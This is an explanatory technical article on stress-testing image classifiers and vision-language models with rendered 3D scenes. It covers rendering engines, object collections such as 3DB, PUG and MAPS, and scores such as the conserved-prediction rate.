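# Stress-testing vision models with rendered scenes: controlled changes of pose, lighting, background and occlusion

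## What a rendered stress test is and what it can show

A rendered stress test evaluates a computer vision model on images from a 3D graphics program instead of photographs. The experimenter builds a scene and changes one or more of its adjustable properties, called scene factors, while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. Scene factors include the height of the camera, the power of a lamp and the background. A nuisance factor is a scene factor that should not affect the right answer. For example, a mug is still a mug when someone turns it round or dims the lights. If the model's answer changes anyway, the experimenter can infer which change in the scene caused it, an inference that a collection of photographs rarely allows.

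### The models under test

Most of the models are image classifiers. A classifier uses the pixels of an image to compute a score for every category on a fixed list, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Researchers call the raw scores logits; a standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one. An ordinary classifier has no way to decline, so even a picture of a blank wall gets some label from the list. The decision margin is the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other category, so a negative margin means an error. In *MAPS*, a collection of 2,618 digital objects for tests of this kind, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) analyse the margin rather than the correct category's score alone, because some changes to a scene raise or lower all the scores together without changing the answer.

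For more than a decade, the usual list of categories has come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the internet. Its most common version has 1,000 categories and over a million training images. The list is slightly odd, with 118 breeds of dog and separate entries for "coffee mug" and "cup". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores fit the labels.

Many vision-language models, which take images and text together, start with web-scale pretraining on hundreds of millions of images or more, usually paired with their online captions instead of hand-made labels. Some, like the widely used CLIP, score how well an image matches a piece of text. A user can turn such a model into a classifier by supplying phrases like "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a bucket". Others take an image with a question and reply in words. Rendered images can be used to test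 these models too. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) tested nine vision-language models on rendered animals, with captions that stated each animal's size, texture and background.

### Shortcuts, and why photographs hide them

Training reinforces any pattern that fits the data, including unintended ones. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not define the category, so a model that relies on it fails elsewhere. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because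 it had learned their position instead of their shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the data.

The usual way of testing could never have exposed this problem. Researchers normally split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. On the stars and moons, at least three rules would pass such a test with the same score: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The same problem occurs with real categories. Geirhos and colleagues cite models that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach.

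Better photographs, such as ones of cows on beaches, are unlikely to settle the matter. A photograph of a cow on a beach probably also differs from one in a meadow in light, distance and angle, and it shows a different cow. Bordes and colleagues raise this objection to NICO++, a photographic collection that sorts objects by their surroundings. Every picture in it has its own background, so when a model fails, nobody can tell whether the object or the setting caused the failure. ObjectNet comes closer to a controlled test, because its photographers deliberately varied viewpoint, rotation and background. But Galella and colleagues point out that it has only a few settings of each factor and no way to change one while keeping the others fixed.

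Photographs also differ in ways that no photographer would think to control. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined about 40 million captioned web images that still carried their camera data. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. These settings leave traces in the pixels that people can't see. To find out whether models use such traces, the group assigned each ImageNet category its own JPEG compression setting, applied it to a chosen share of the category's images, and trained networks on the result. The larger the share, the more the compression interfered with recognition. The link between category and compression in the original ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), so this cue may do little harm there. But real photographs of the same object on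 different backgrounds can also differ in such traces, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

### How a renderer makes an image

Rendering turns a description of a 3D scene into a 2D image. The description includes a mesh for each object, which represents its surface as a net of small flat polygons, and materials, which determine how each surface reflects light. It also gives the position, colour and power of each light, and the position, direction and lens of the camera. The renderer computes the colour of every pixel from this description.

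The two common ways to render a scene are rasterisation and path tracing. Rasterisation, which video games depend on, finds the surface behind each pixel and then estimates the light on that surface with fast approximations. Path tracing follows light as it bounces around the scene, which is slower but physically more accurate. Blender, a free graphics program that many of these tests use, includes an engine of each kind. Its manual page *Render Engines* recommends Eevee, the rasteriser, for interactive work and Cycles, the path tracer, for photorealistic final images.

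Path tracers estimate the solution of the rendering equation, which James Kajiya and, independently, David Immel and colleagues introduced in 1986. In words: the light that leaves a point on a surface in some direction is the light the point itself emits that way, plus the part of all the arriving light that the surface scatters that way. In symbols close to those that Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, use:

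$$L_o(p,\omega_o)=L_e(p,\omega_o)+\int_{H} f_s(p,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(p,\omega_i)\,(n\cdot\omega_i)\,d\omega_i$$

Here *p* is the point and *ω_o* the outgoing direction. *L_o* is the light that leaves the point, *L_e* the light it emits, and *L_i* the light that arrives from direction *ω_i*. The function *f_s* describes how much of the light from *ω_i* the material sends towards *ω_o*. The factor *n·ω_i*, where *n* is the direction perpendicular to the surface, reduces the contribution of light that strikes at a slant. The integral adds up the contributions from all directions in the hemisphere *H* above the surface.

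The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point has left another, so the unknown quantity appears on both sides. The textbook chapter *The Light Transport Equation* in PBR Book gives the example of a brightly lit red object that casts a reddish tint on whatever is nearby. Exact solutions exist only for very simple scenes. A path tracer therefore picks directions at random, follows the light along them, and averages the results, weighting each one to correct for how likely its direction was to be picked. Too few samples leave grain in the image, which can affect an experiment. In *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) measured how well small patches of an image keep their pattern of light and dark when the lighting changes. Patches in shadow gave erratic results, which the researchers attributed to sampling noise from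 the renderer.

Because path tracing simulates the physics of light, changing one thing in a scene can change many pixels. When the experimenter turns a mug, its shadow moves, and so do its reflection in the table and the faint colour it casts on the wall. The rest of the scene's description stays fixed, but the shadow has to move for the image to show a mug that has been turned.

### The test as a function

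Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, write such a test in a compact form that suits the whole field:

$$x=g(\theta,\psi,\kappa),\qquad y=f(x)$$

The renderer *g* makes the image *x*, and the model *f* returns the answer *y*. The experimenter varies the scene factor *θ*. *ψ* covers the object and the lighting, which stay the same within a comparison but differ between comparisons. *κ* covers the constants of the scene, such as the furniture and the camera's lens. In the study by Ruiz and colleagues, *θ* was, for example, the angle of an object, varied in steps of 15 degrees. The study combined 92 objects with 27 lighting environments for *ψ*, giving 2,484 comparisons for each factor, and used a kitchen for *κ*.

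An example scene has one mug on a table. In the reference condition, the easy, ordinary setting with which the experimenter compares every change, the mug's handle is in profile. The experimenter then turns the mug about its vertical axis and renders the scene again. The scores below are invented.

| Rotation | Handle | "Coffee mug" | Best other category | Decision margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
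| 0° (reference) | in profile | 9.1 | 7.0 ("cup") | 2.1 | coffee mug |
| 45° | partly behind the mug | 8.0 | 7.3 ("cup") | 0.7 | coffee mug |
| 90° | out of sight | 6.3 | 7.4 ("cup") | −1.1 | cup |

Ruiz and colleagues summarise such comparisons across many objects with the conserved-prediction rate, which is the share of objects the model recognises in the reference condition that it still recognises after the change.

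### What a wrong answer is evidence for

The test by itself supports only the conclusion that the rotation changed the model's answer. Without more evidence, it doesn't show that the model relies on a shortcut or that it will fail on real mugs, though people also draw those conclusions from a table like this.

That conclusion is secure because nothing else in the scene's description differed between the two images, and a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same image. (A vision-language model whose replies are partly random needs several runs per image, and a path tracer needs enough samples to limit grain.) Bordes and colleagues reason similarly about a rendered elephant. If a model recognises the elephant on a road but not the identical elephant in a museum, the change of background caused the failure. But the conclusion about the mug holds only for this mug, in this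 light, on this table. Averaging over many values of *ψ* extends it to many mugs and lights, but *κ* stays fixed, so a result from one kitchen may not hold in another room.

The table does not show why the rotation mattered, so it cannot establish that the model relies on a shortcut. The model may depend on the handle, but that would hardly count as a shortcut, because the handle is a good part of what distinguishes a mug from a cup. Or the training photographs may include few mugs seen from this side, which would make the view unfamiliar. Galella and colleagues found that camera distance and elevation were among the strongest influences on the decision margin in all 20 models they tested, and they suggest that ImageNet has too few pictures from the troublesome distances and heights. They are right to write "presumably", because rendered images cannot show what the training set contained.

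Evidence for a shortcut requires a cue that accompanied the category in training and answers that follow the cue when the experimenter separates the two. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this design for robots that follow language instructions. Suppose that in training, task A always came with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B. The experimenter then pairs the instruction for A with cue B and the instruction for B with cue A. A robot that carries out the task matching the cue has learned the shortcut, and the share of trials in which it does so measures how strongly it depends on the cue.

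Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, noticed that a ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, recognised a rendered mug less often when the inside was visible. To explain this effect of viewpoint, they looked through ImageNet, saw that the mugs there usually hold coffee, and guessed that the classifier was using the coffee. They tested this by rendering the mug from views that showed the inside and filling it with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's prediction stayed the same across all the liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and more water or milk shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket" and "cup".

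This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the effect of viewpoint was, though there are reasons for caution. The group inspected the training photographs but did not count them. The experiment also covers only half of a full crossing, because the group did not put coffee in a bucket to see whether the classifier would answer "mug". The mug, one of the group's 16 test objects, was also hard for this classifier from the start. It got the mug right in only 13.4% of plain views on a white background.

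The experiment also depended on someone thinking of coffee as a cue to test, since a renderer can vary only the cues the experimenter has thought of. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding the unwanted associations in vision-language models as an unsolved problem, because nobody has a list of them in advance.

Some errors can be explained without reference to what the model has learned, because the image no longer shows enough to identify the object. If a mug is turned so that its handle is hidden, a person might well call it a cup too. Rotation is no longer a nuisance factor at that angle, because it hides the part that the correct label depends on. An object can also be too small in the image to recognise. Galella and colleagues ran an automatic search for camera, light and background settings under which standard classifiers would recognise each of their 2,618 objects. For five objects, the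 search found no such settings with any of the three classifiers they used. Most of the five were long and thin, such as a bullet train and a chain, and covered very few pixels even at the closest distance the search allowed. When the group let the camera come closer, one of the same classifiers recognised all five, so the earlier failures were due to the distance limit rather than to a shortcut or a defect in the digital objects. Recording how many pixels the object covers and which of its parts are visible, and asking people to label the same images, helps to identify such errors.

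Whether the model will fail in the real world depends partly on things outside the test. A renderer can show a mug from every angle equally often, but the way people put mugs down makes some angles more common than others, and a robot that is unsure of one view can move and take another. Galella and colleagues say that their collection is for comparing models and does not measure robustness in deployment. The model may also fail because of flaws in the rendered image. Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some of their scenes in a real room, and the model's success or failure on the photographs matched the rendered result in 85% of cases, which is encouraging for that room and those objects.

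How well a simulation agrees with real footage depends on what one wants to know. Veeravasarapu and colleagues compared simulated with real video on their measure of how well patches keep their pattern of light and dark, where 1 means perfectly. The simulation put daylight, fog and night in the same order as the real footage did. For patches on an edge under changing light, the values were close, at 0.81 in simulation and 0.83 in reality, but on the boundary of a shadow they were 0.09 and 0.60. This simulator would have given the right answer about whether night is harder than fog, but would have badly misled anyone studying how an algorithm copes with the edge of a shadow.

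## Choosing the rendering engine, the objects and the scenes

A rendered stress test needs an engine to draw the scene, objects from categories the model can recognize, and surroundings to put them in. Several good engines exist, and they differ mainly in how they balance realism and speed. Suitable objects are much scarcer, which has limited the size of most tests.

### Blender and the game engines

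Leclerc and colleagues built 3DB, a framework for testing vision models, on Blender because it balances ease of use, realism and speed. Python scripts can control Blender's functions, including some that few experimenters would want to write themselves, such as the built-in sky model the group used to simulate different times of day. Realistic rendering is slow, however, and one image with a complex background took about 15 seconds. The group still produced around 100 images per second by spreading the work over many processor cores, which implies that roughly 1,500 images were in progress at once.

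Game engines are much faster because a game has to redraw its world many times a second. Qiu and Yuille (2016), in *UnrealCV*, showed early on how to use one for testing. Their plugin for Unreal Engine 4 lets an outside program control a game world with short text commands, for example to move the camera or change the strength of a lamp. Any world compiled with the plugin could serve as a test scene. In a demonstration, they moved the camera around a sofa in a virtual living room and ran an object detector on the images. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1, varied between 0.1 and 1.0 with the viewpoint, although people could easily find the sofa in every view.

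The PUG datasets use the next version, Unreal Engine 5. In *PUG*, Bordes and colleagues describe how they bought or downloaded 3D objects and environments and imported them into Unreal's editor. They made the scene adjustable by adding blueprints, which are programs drawn as diagrams. They then compiled the result into a program that runs on ordinary GPU servers and accepts instructions over a network connection. A Python script sends this program a description of the scene, followed by a command to freeze it, and receives an image. Rendering a 512 by 512 image takes about one second on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The group rendered the roughly 200,000 images of its animal dataset in about an hour on 64 GPUs.

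Anyone can download those images, but rendering new ones is harder. Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, found that the released Python code was incomplete and did not work, and that the part that runs inside Unreal was missing. The licence forbids commercial use and the training of generative models, and Epic Games, which makes Unreal, sets its own terms for the engine and its content. If an object's creator asks for its removal, Meta will stop hosting any version of the dataset that contains it, so later researchers might be unable to repeat a published test on the same images.

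Gutbier therefore wrote an open-source plugin that works entirely inside Unreal Engine 5. The first version, made with blueprints, took about a second per image. The second, written mostly in C++, took about 0.06 seconds on the same desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Part of the speedup came from removing a screenshot function that rendered every image again.

This speed can make controlled tests less reliable, because Lumen, Unreal's system for indirect light, needs many frames to adjust after a lamp changes colour. An image captured too early would still contain some light from the previous setting, so two images with the same scene description could differ. Gutbier's plugin waits 0.05 seconds before each capture, a delay tuned by hand to the slowest scene. A path tracer like Cycles avoids this problem because it computes each image from scratch.

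ThreeDWorld, a general platform for interactive simulation, is built on Unity, the other major game engine. Its users set up scenes through a programming interface, but the simulator behind the interface is closed source. Bordes and colleagues object that this limits what outsiders can contribute, and they recommend that researchers work in Unreal directly. That advice makes sense, although they have not released their own Unreal code, which leaves outsiders with much the same difficulty. Both engines are also used in simulators for driving and robotics.

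### Differentiable renderers

Mitsuba 3, a path tracer made for research, can compute something that Blender's usual engines cannot: how each pixel would change if a property of the scene changed slightly. Researchers call such a renderer differentiable. Let *x* be the image, *θ* a scene factor, and *ℓ* any number computed from the model's response, such as the decision margin. The chain rule then gives

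$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The first term on the right comes from the neural network, and the second from the renderer. With both, the experimenter can work out which way to turn the object or move the lamp to raise or lower the margin. Without the second term, the experimenter has to try settings and compare the results. Beilharz and Wallis used these derivatives to adjust an object's shape or material step by step until a network responded to it almost as it did to a target object. In their main illustration, the starting object is a sphere and the target is a dragon.

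The derivatives are hard to compute at edges. When an object moves slightly, a point on its outline can jump from the object's colour to the background's, and ordinary differentiation misses the jump. Mitsuba therefore needs special methods for outlines and the edges of shadows. These matter in stress tests because a change of pose or a new obstacle alters the image largely through its outlines. Memory is another limit. Beilharz and Wallis could reconstruct shapes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but needed 48 for materials, which required full path tracing.

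Mitsuba's raw output also needs conversion before a classifier can use it. The renderer returns physical amounts of light with no upper limit, whereas classifiers learn from photographs whose pixel values have a fixed range. Beilharz and Wallis compress the values into that range and apply the standard brightness curve for screens. Without this step, the model might fail because of the number format instead of the scene.

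### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

An experimenter can reconstruct a scene from photographs or video instead of building it by hand. A neural radiance field is a small network trained to store the colour and density of every point in the scene, but rendering from it is slow. *Computer vision training dataset generation for robotic environments using Gaussian splatting* (2025) explains that Gaussian splatting replaces the network with an explicit collection of soft blobs. Each blob has a position, a size and orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can depend on the viewing direction. The computer only has to project the blobs onto the image, so it can render in real time.

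Gaussian splatting is attractive because nobody has to model the object. de Carvalho, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Meshless Domain Randomization via Explicit Parameter Perturbation of 3D Gaussian Splatting*, reconstructed a moth and a fly from phone videos. Insects are hard to represent as meshes because they combine fine hairs, half-transparent wings and solid bodies. After cleaning, the reconstructed moth consisted of 95,406 blobs and the fly of 9,166. The researchers then edited the blobs' colours to imitate different lighting, or replaced the colours with random patterns, to produce varied training images.

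For a tester, the main limitation is that the reconstruction includes the original light. The blobs store the colours that the phone recorded, so a new lamp in the virtual scene does not brighten the moth or make it cast a shadow. The group could shift the overall colour and approximately rotate the main direction of the light, but this falls well short of simulating a lamp. The insects' legs and wings are also fixed, and the reconstructions have the blur of close-up phone video.

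Even the unedited reconstructions differ slightly from the video. The group compared the features that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, computes from each. On a scale from 0 (the two sets of images overlap) to 1 (they are far apart), the distance was 0.14 for the moth and 0.15 for the fly. Reconstructed objects are therefore better suited to questions about viewpoint than about lighting. ViewFool, which Galella and colleagues list among earlier test collections, rendered 100 objects from neural radiance fields and varied only the camera.

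| Engine or method | Realism | Speed | Control | Openness and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender with Cycles | simulates the physics of light | about 15 s for a complex scene | broad, through Python | free and open source |
| Unreal Engine 5 | detailed, with approximated indirect light | about 0.06 to 1 s | broad, but needs a plugin or custom program | Epic's terms apply |
| ThreeDWorld (Unity) | photorealistic | interactive | through its programming interface | closed back end |
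| Mitsuba 3 | simulates the physics of light | demands much GPU memory | adds derivatives | open source |
| Gaussian splatting | close to the source photographs | real time | camera and colours, but no new lamps | depends on the software and photographs |

The times come from different computers and scenes, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Path tracing is worth the extra rendering time in a study of shadows or reflections, but a test with hundreds of thousands of combinations may be practical only in a game engine.

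Availability narrows the choice further. Gutbier's plugin is public, though the thesis reports tests only on Windows. Galella and colleagues plan to release their Blender code when their 2026 paper is published, and Beilharz and Wallis promise to release theirs after review. 3DB, which dates from 2021, is one of the easier places to begin because its repository includes a starter kit with objects, environments and replacement textures.

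### How a test runs in 3DB

The workflow of 3DB has five steps, and most tests of this kind go through something similar:

1. In the setup, the user collects meshes of objects that the model should recognise, and environments to place them in.
2. The user defines the search space by choosing which properties of the scene may vary, and over what range. 3DB calls each adjustable property a control.
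3. A search policy picks the combinations to render. The simplest policy is a grid, which works through regularly spaced values.
4. The user loads the model, which can be a classifier or an object detector.
5. For the analysis, 3DB records the model's answer for every image and displays the results in a web dashboard. One panel shows the failures, another the results for a single object, and a third the averages over all objects and environments.

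A single configuration file specifies the model, the renderer and the controls, as Leclerc and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary. The main program then sends scenes to other machines, which render them, run the model and return its answers.

Rendered controls change the 3D scene before the engine draws it, for example by turning the object or replacing its material. Post-processor controls alter the finished picture, for example by adding noise or blur. The two kinds of control can look alike while testing different things. Darkening a finished image affects the whole picture by one rule, but dimming one lamp in a room also changes the shadows and leaves the light from the window as it was. Testing how a model performs under a dimmer lamp therefore requires a rendered control.

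3DB comes with more than ten controls, and users can add their own by writing a function that takes the state of the scene and returns a changed one. The coffee experiment described earlier needed a new control to pour liquids into the mug. One researcher took that experiment from first idea to finished chart in less than a day. Users can also replace Blender with Mitsuba if they need more accuracy, or with a rasteriser if they need speed.

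For each image, 3DB can also save a map that links every pixel to a place on the object's surface. The experimenter can use these maps to compute how often the model is right when a particular part, such as the inside of a mug, is in view.

### Surroundings

The choice of surroundings affects how well a test can separate the effects of background and lighting. Leclerc and colleagues used panoramic photographs that record the brightness of a place in every direction. The panorama both appears behind the object and lights it, so the object fits its surroundings convincingly. But changing the panorama changes both the background and the lighting, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

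The 64 environments in PUG are 3D worlds such as a museum, a beach and a subway, and changing the world probably changes the light as well. MAPS avoids this problem by placing each object alone in front of a plain background of adjustable colour, lit by a single lamp. Its results are easier to interpret, but they cannot show how clutter or a misleading setting affects a model. Galella and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not yet offer other objects, a ground surface, partial occlusion or texture changes.

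### The supply of objects

A mesh for testing an ImageNet classifier has to look realistic, belong clearly to one of the 1,000 categories, and have a licence that permits its use. Few meshes meet all these conditions. For 3DB, Leclerc and colleagues took some objects from YCB, a research collection of household items with ready-made 3D models. They bought others on Amazon and scanned them, and ended up with 16 categories. The usual scanning methods could not capture how metallic or reflective a surface was and often recorded reflections as part of the object's colour, so the group had to correct the materials by hand.

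Paying for objects helps, but it doesn't guarantee their quality. PUG's ImageNet test has 724 objects in 151 categories, and Bordes and colleagues say the quality of those from Sketchfab, a website with millions of 3D models, varies significantly. Gutbier, who could use only free objects, settled for seven categories with four meshes each. Some promising meshes did not work in Unreal or needed too much repair. Gutbier dropped others, such as oranges, because they became unrecognisable when the material or light changed. Dropping them is a sensible way to keep the labels valid, but it also removes the objects whose identity depends most on colour and texture.

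MAPS is much larger, with 2,618 meshes in 560 categories. Galella and colleagues searched Sketchfab by hand for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, noted up to eight realistic candidates for each, and rejected cartoon-like or simplified models. They first accepted every Creative Commons licence, but later kept only meshes in the public domain or under licences that require just credit. A single mesh with a ban on commercial use could otherwise have restricted the whole collection. They also removed AI-generated meshes and those whose creators had opted out of AI uses.

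The group then inspected the parts of every mesh, deleted display stands and other scenery, and split files with several objects, such as a set of chairs, into separate entries. Next, a program aligned the meshes so that the heavier end was down and objects in the same category faced the same way, and people corrected its mistakes. Without this alignment, a camera angle of 30 degrees would give a different view of each chair. Finally, the program centred every object and scaled it so that its farthest point lay 0.5 units from the centre. Each category has at least one mesh, and the median is four.

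### Checking that the objects are recognisable

A mesh that looks right to a person can still be useless for a test if no classifier recognises it. The automatic search by Galella and colleagues, mentioned earlier, guards against this. It covered nine scene factors: the hue and saturation of the background, the direction, distance, height and roll of the camera, and the direction, height and power of the light.

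The group used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a method that needs no derivatives and therefore works with Blender. In each round, it draws a small number of candidate settings at random from a bell-shaped cloud:

$$\theta_i=m+\sigma\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$$

Each *θ_i* is a list of nine values, one per factor. The centre of the cloud is *m*, its overall size is *σ*, and the matrix *C* determines its shape. The program renders every candidate and ranks it by the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct category *c*:

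$$\log p_c=s_c-\log\sum_{k=1}^{1000}e^{s_k}$$

where *s_k* is the classifier's score for category *k*. CMA-ES then moves the centre towards the better candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions where they lie. Suppose that a mug is recognisable only when the camera is close and the light is high. The cloud gradually stretches along that combination, so the next round contains more settings of this sort. The search stops as soon as one image gets the right answer. Otherwise it continues for up to 100 rounds and can start again from a new random point, with ten attempts in all.

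Galella and colleagues report six candidates per round, but the standard formula they cite, 4 + ⌊3 ln *d*⌋, gives ten for *d* = 9 factors, so one of the two must be a mistake. With either number, the search could try several thousand images per object, but it seldom needed that many.

The group ran the search with three classifiers: AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012; ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network; and ViT-B/16, a transformer that compares patches of the image with one another. AlexNet recognised 98.6% of the meshes in at least one setting, and the other two each recognised 99.5%. ViT-B/16 typically needed only seven rounds.

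The scaling of the meshes helps to explain why all three classifiers at first missed the five mostly elongated objects described earlier. Scaling a train by its farthest point fits its full length into the same sphere as a mug, so its body becomes very thin. The group had initially kept the camera at least one unit from the centre so that it would not pass through the objects, but later relaxed this limit for these five.

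A mesh passes if a single image succeeds, so these high percentages do not show that models recognise the objects reliably. In a later test, the group rendered each object in 5,000 settings spread over the whole range. Every scarf in that test had passed the check, but none of 20 models, including the three from the search, recognised a scarf even once. Gutbier's check was closer to normal use. It showed the objects from the front, in their original materials and under white light, against eight backgrounds. The best of eight models recognised 70.5% of these images and the worst 29%.

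### Which categories are missing

MAPS covers 560 ImageNet categories, but unevenly. It includes at least 80% of the musical instrument, furniture and vehicle categories, but only about 13% of the mammals. Dogs account for much of this gap, since only five of ImageNet's 118 breeds have a mesh.

More generally, specific categories are less likely to be present than broad ones. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, with "dog" above "terrier" and each kind of terrier below that. Galella and colleagues modelled the chance *p* that MAPS includes a category at depth *d* of this hierarchy:

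$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 d,\qquad \beta_1=-0.28$$

Each further level lowers the odds of inclusion by about 24%, since *e*^−0.28 is roughly 0.76. The pattern remains without the dogs, with a coefficient of −0.24.

An average over MAPS therefore mainly describes how well models recognise man-made objects of fairly general kinds. It may not hold for closely related animals, where a classifier must rely on small differences in fur or markings. PUG's animal dataset has 70 animals, from goldfish to elephants, but only one mesh of each. If a model fails on the elephant, the experimenter cannot tell whether it fails on elephants in general or only on this mesh.

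## Choosing a reference condition and a score

A classifier can be much less or much more accurate on renderings of a mesh than on photographs of the same kind of object, even before the experimenter changes anything in the scene. Part of this difference is the rendering shift, the error caused by using a rendering instead of a photograph. A good score separates the rendering shift from the effect of the scene factor. Which of two models looks more robust can also depend on the choice of score.

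### Why raw accuracy misleads

Leclerc and colleagues measured the accuracy of their classifier, ResNet-18, before they varied anything. They rendered the objects from 3DB's 16 categories in easy poses on a white background and compared the classifier's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs of the same categories.

| Object | Renderings (%) | Photographs (%) | Difference (points) |
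|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84 | −66.5 |
| Pitcher | 7.9 | 52 | −44.1 |
| Teapot | 47.8 | 80 | −32.2 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42 | −28.6 |
| Shoe | 59.2 | 82 | −22.8 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54 | +11.6 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82 | +13.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82 | +14.8 |
| Sandal | 88.0 | 66 | +22.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40 | +23.3 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76 | +24.0 |
| Orange | 98.5 | 72 | +26.5 |
| Tennis ball | 100.0 | 68 | +32.0 |
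| Baseball | 100.0 | 66 | +34.0 |
| Power drill | 87.5 | 40 | +47.5 |
| Spatula | 76.1 | 18 | +58.1 |

The differences run in both directions and largely cancel out on average. The classifier scored 69.8% on the renderings and 62.8% on the photographs, so anyone who looked only at these averages would miss the problem with bowls and mugs. The differences existed before the test began, and rendering is not their only cause, since the photographs show many different objects, often in clutter or at odd angles.

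Suppose that under dim light the classifier recognised the mug in 10% of images and the lemon in 70% (these two figures are invented). Accuracy would have fallen from the reference condition by only 3.4 points for the mug and by 30 for the lemon, but someone comparing raw accuracies might conclude that dim light is a bigger problem for mugs.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Ruiz and colleagues tested Swin, a transformer, against ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows heavily from transformers. The "small" versions have 50 million parameters each and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (83.1% for ConvNeXt and 83.2% for Swin). On the group's rendered images, ConvNeXt scored 27.7% and Swin scored 22.1%. The group concludes that ConvNeXt generalises better to rendered images, but many of the images also show objects that are tiny, partly hidden or turned away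 from the camera. ConvNeXt could have done better because it copes better with renderings, with these changes, or with both.

A short formula separates the possibilities. Let *θ̃* be the reference condition, *θ* the changed setting, and *a* the model's accuracy. Then

$$a(\theta)=a(\tilde\theta)\,c(\theta)+\bigl(1-a(\tilde\theta)\bigr)\,r(\theta)$$

where *c* is the conserved-prediction rate, and *r* is the share of objects that the model got wrong in the reference condition but gets right after the change. A model can have the higher accuracy after a change just because it started higher.

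### Counterfactual Simulation Testing

Ruiz and colleagues developed Counterfactual Simulation Testing to measure *c* by itself. The experimenter first renders every object under every light in the reference condition and sets aside the scenes that the model gets wrong. The experimenter then changes one scene factor in the remaining scenes and counts how many the model still gets right. In the notation introduced earlier, where *g* is the renderer, *ψ* the object and lighting, and *κ* the rest of the scene, the conserved-prediction rate of model *f* is

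$$C_f(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S_f|}\sum_{\psi\in S_f}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(g(\theta,\psi,\kappa))=y_\psi\bigr],\qquad S_f=\{\psi: f(g(\tilde\theta,\psi,\kappa))=y_\psi\}$$

Here *y_ψ* is the correct category, *S_f* is the set of scenes that the model recognises in the reference condition, and the bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. (The published formula defines the set in terms of *θ*, but the group's explanation makes sense only if it contains objects and lights.)

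The group built the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD) for this purpose in ThreeDWorld. It contains 272,000 images, made from the 92 objects and 27 lighting environments mentioned earlier, with five kinds of variation:

- The object makes a full turn about its vertical axis, in steps of 15 degrees.
- The camera circles the object in steps of 30 degrees.
- The camera rises from level with the object to directly above it, in steps of 5 degrees.
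- The object shrinks from full size to a fifth of it, in steps of 0.05.
- One of three other objects passes between the camera and the object.

The 92 objects belong to 17 ImageNet categories, with 15 pillows and 10 computer mice but only one microwave and one cowboy hat. An average over objects therefore gives pillows 15 times as much weight as microwaves. The group left out iPods and paintbrushes because all the networks did very badly on them.

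The group argues that the reference condition should be the easiest one available, so that plenty of scenes remain to be tested. It used 45 degrees as the reference for camera height and the full-size object as the reference for size. At full size, the largest ConvNeXt had the right category among its five highest-scoring answers in 93.8% of scenes, and the largest Swin in 90.5%. If the easiest setting is chosen from the test results themselves, part of its high accuracy may be luck, which would make every other setting look slightly worse by comparison. Choosing it on separate objects avoids this.

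In its main comparisons of conserved-prediction rates, the group counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top five. It did so because the objects stand on a table and "dining table" is an ImageNet category, so a network could recognise the object and still rank the table first. The top-five rule deals with this but is lenient. In the earlier example of the rotated mug, the classifier's answer changed from "coffee mug" to "cup", but the prediction would still count as conserved under this rule unless at least four more categories had also overtaken "coffee mug".

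### What the comparison found

ConvNeXt and Swin networks both lost many correct predictions when the camera moved from 45 degrees down to the object's level or up to directly above it. From above, the best network, the largest ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct predictions. Every ConvNeXt did better from high angles than the Swin of the same size. At low angles the pattern was less consistent, and the small ConvNeXt did especially badly.

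ConvNeXt also did better on average when the object turned, and its lead was larger when the camera circled the object instead. The group suggests that ConvNeXt handles changes in lighting better, since many scenes have a bright window behind the object, and circling the camera shows the object lit from different sides. That is plausible, but the part of the kitchen behind the object also changes as the camera circles, so the background could explain some of the difference.

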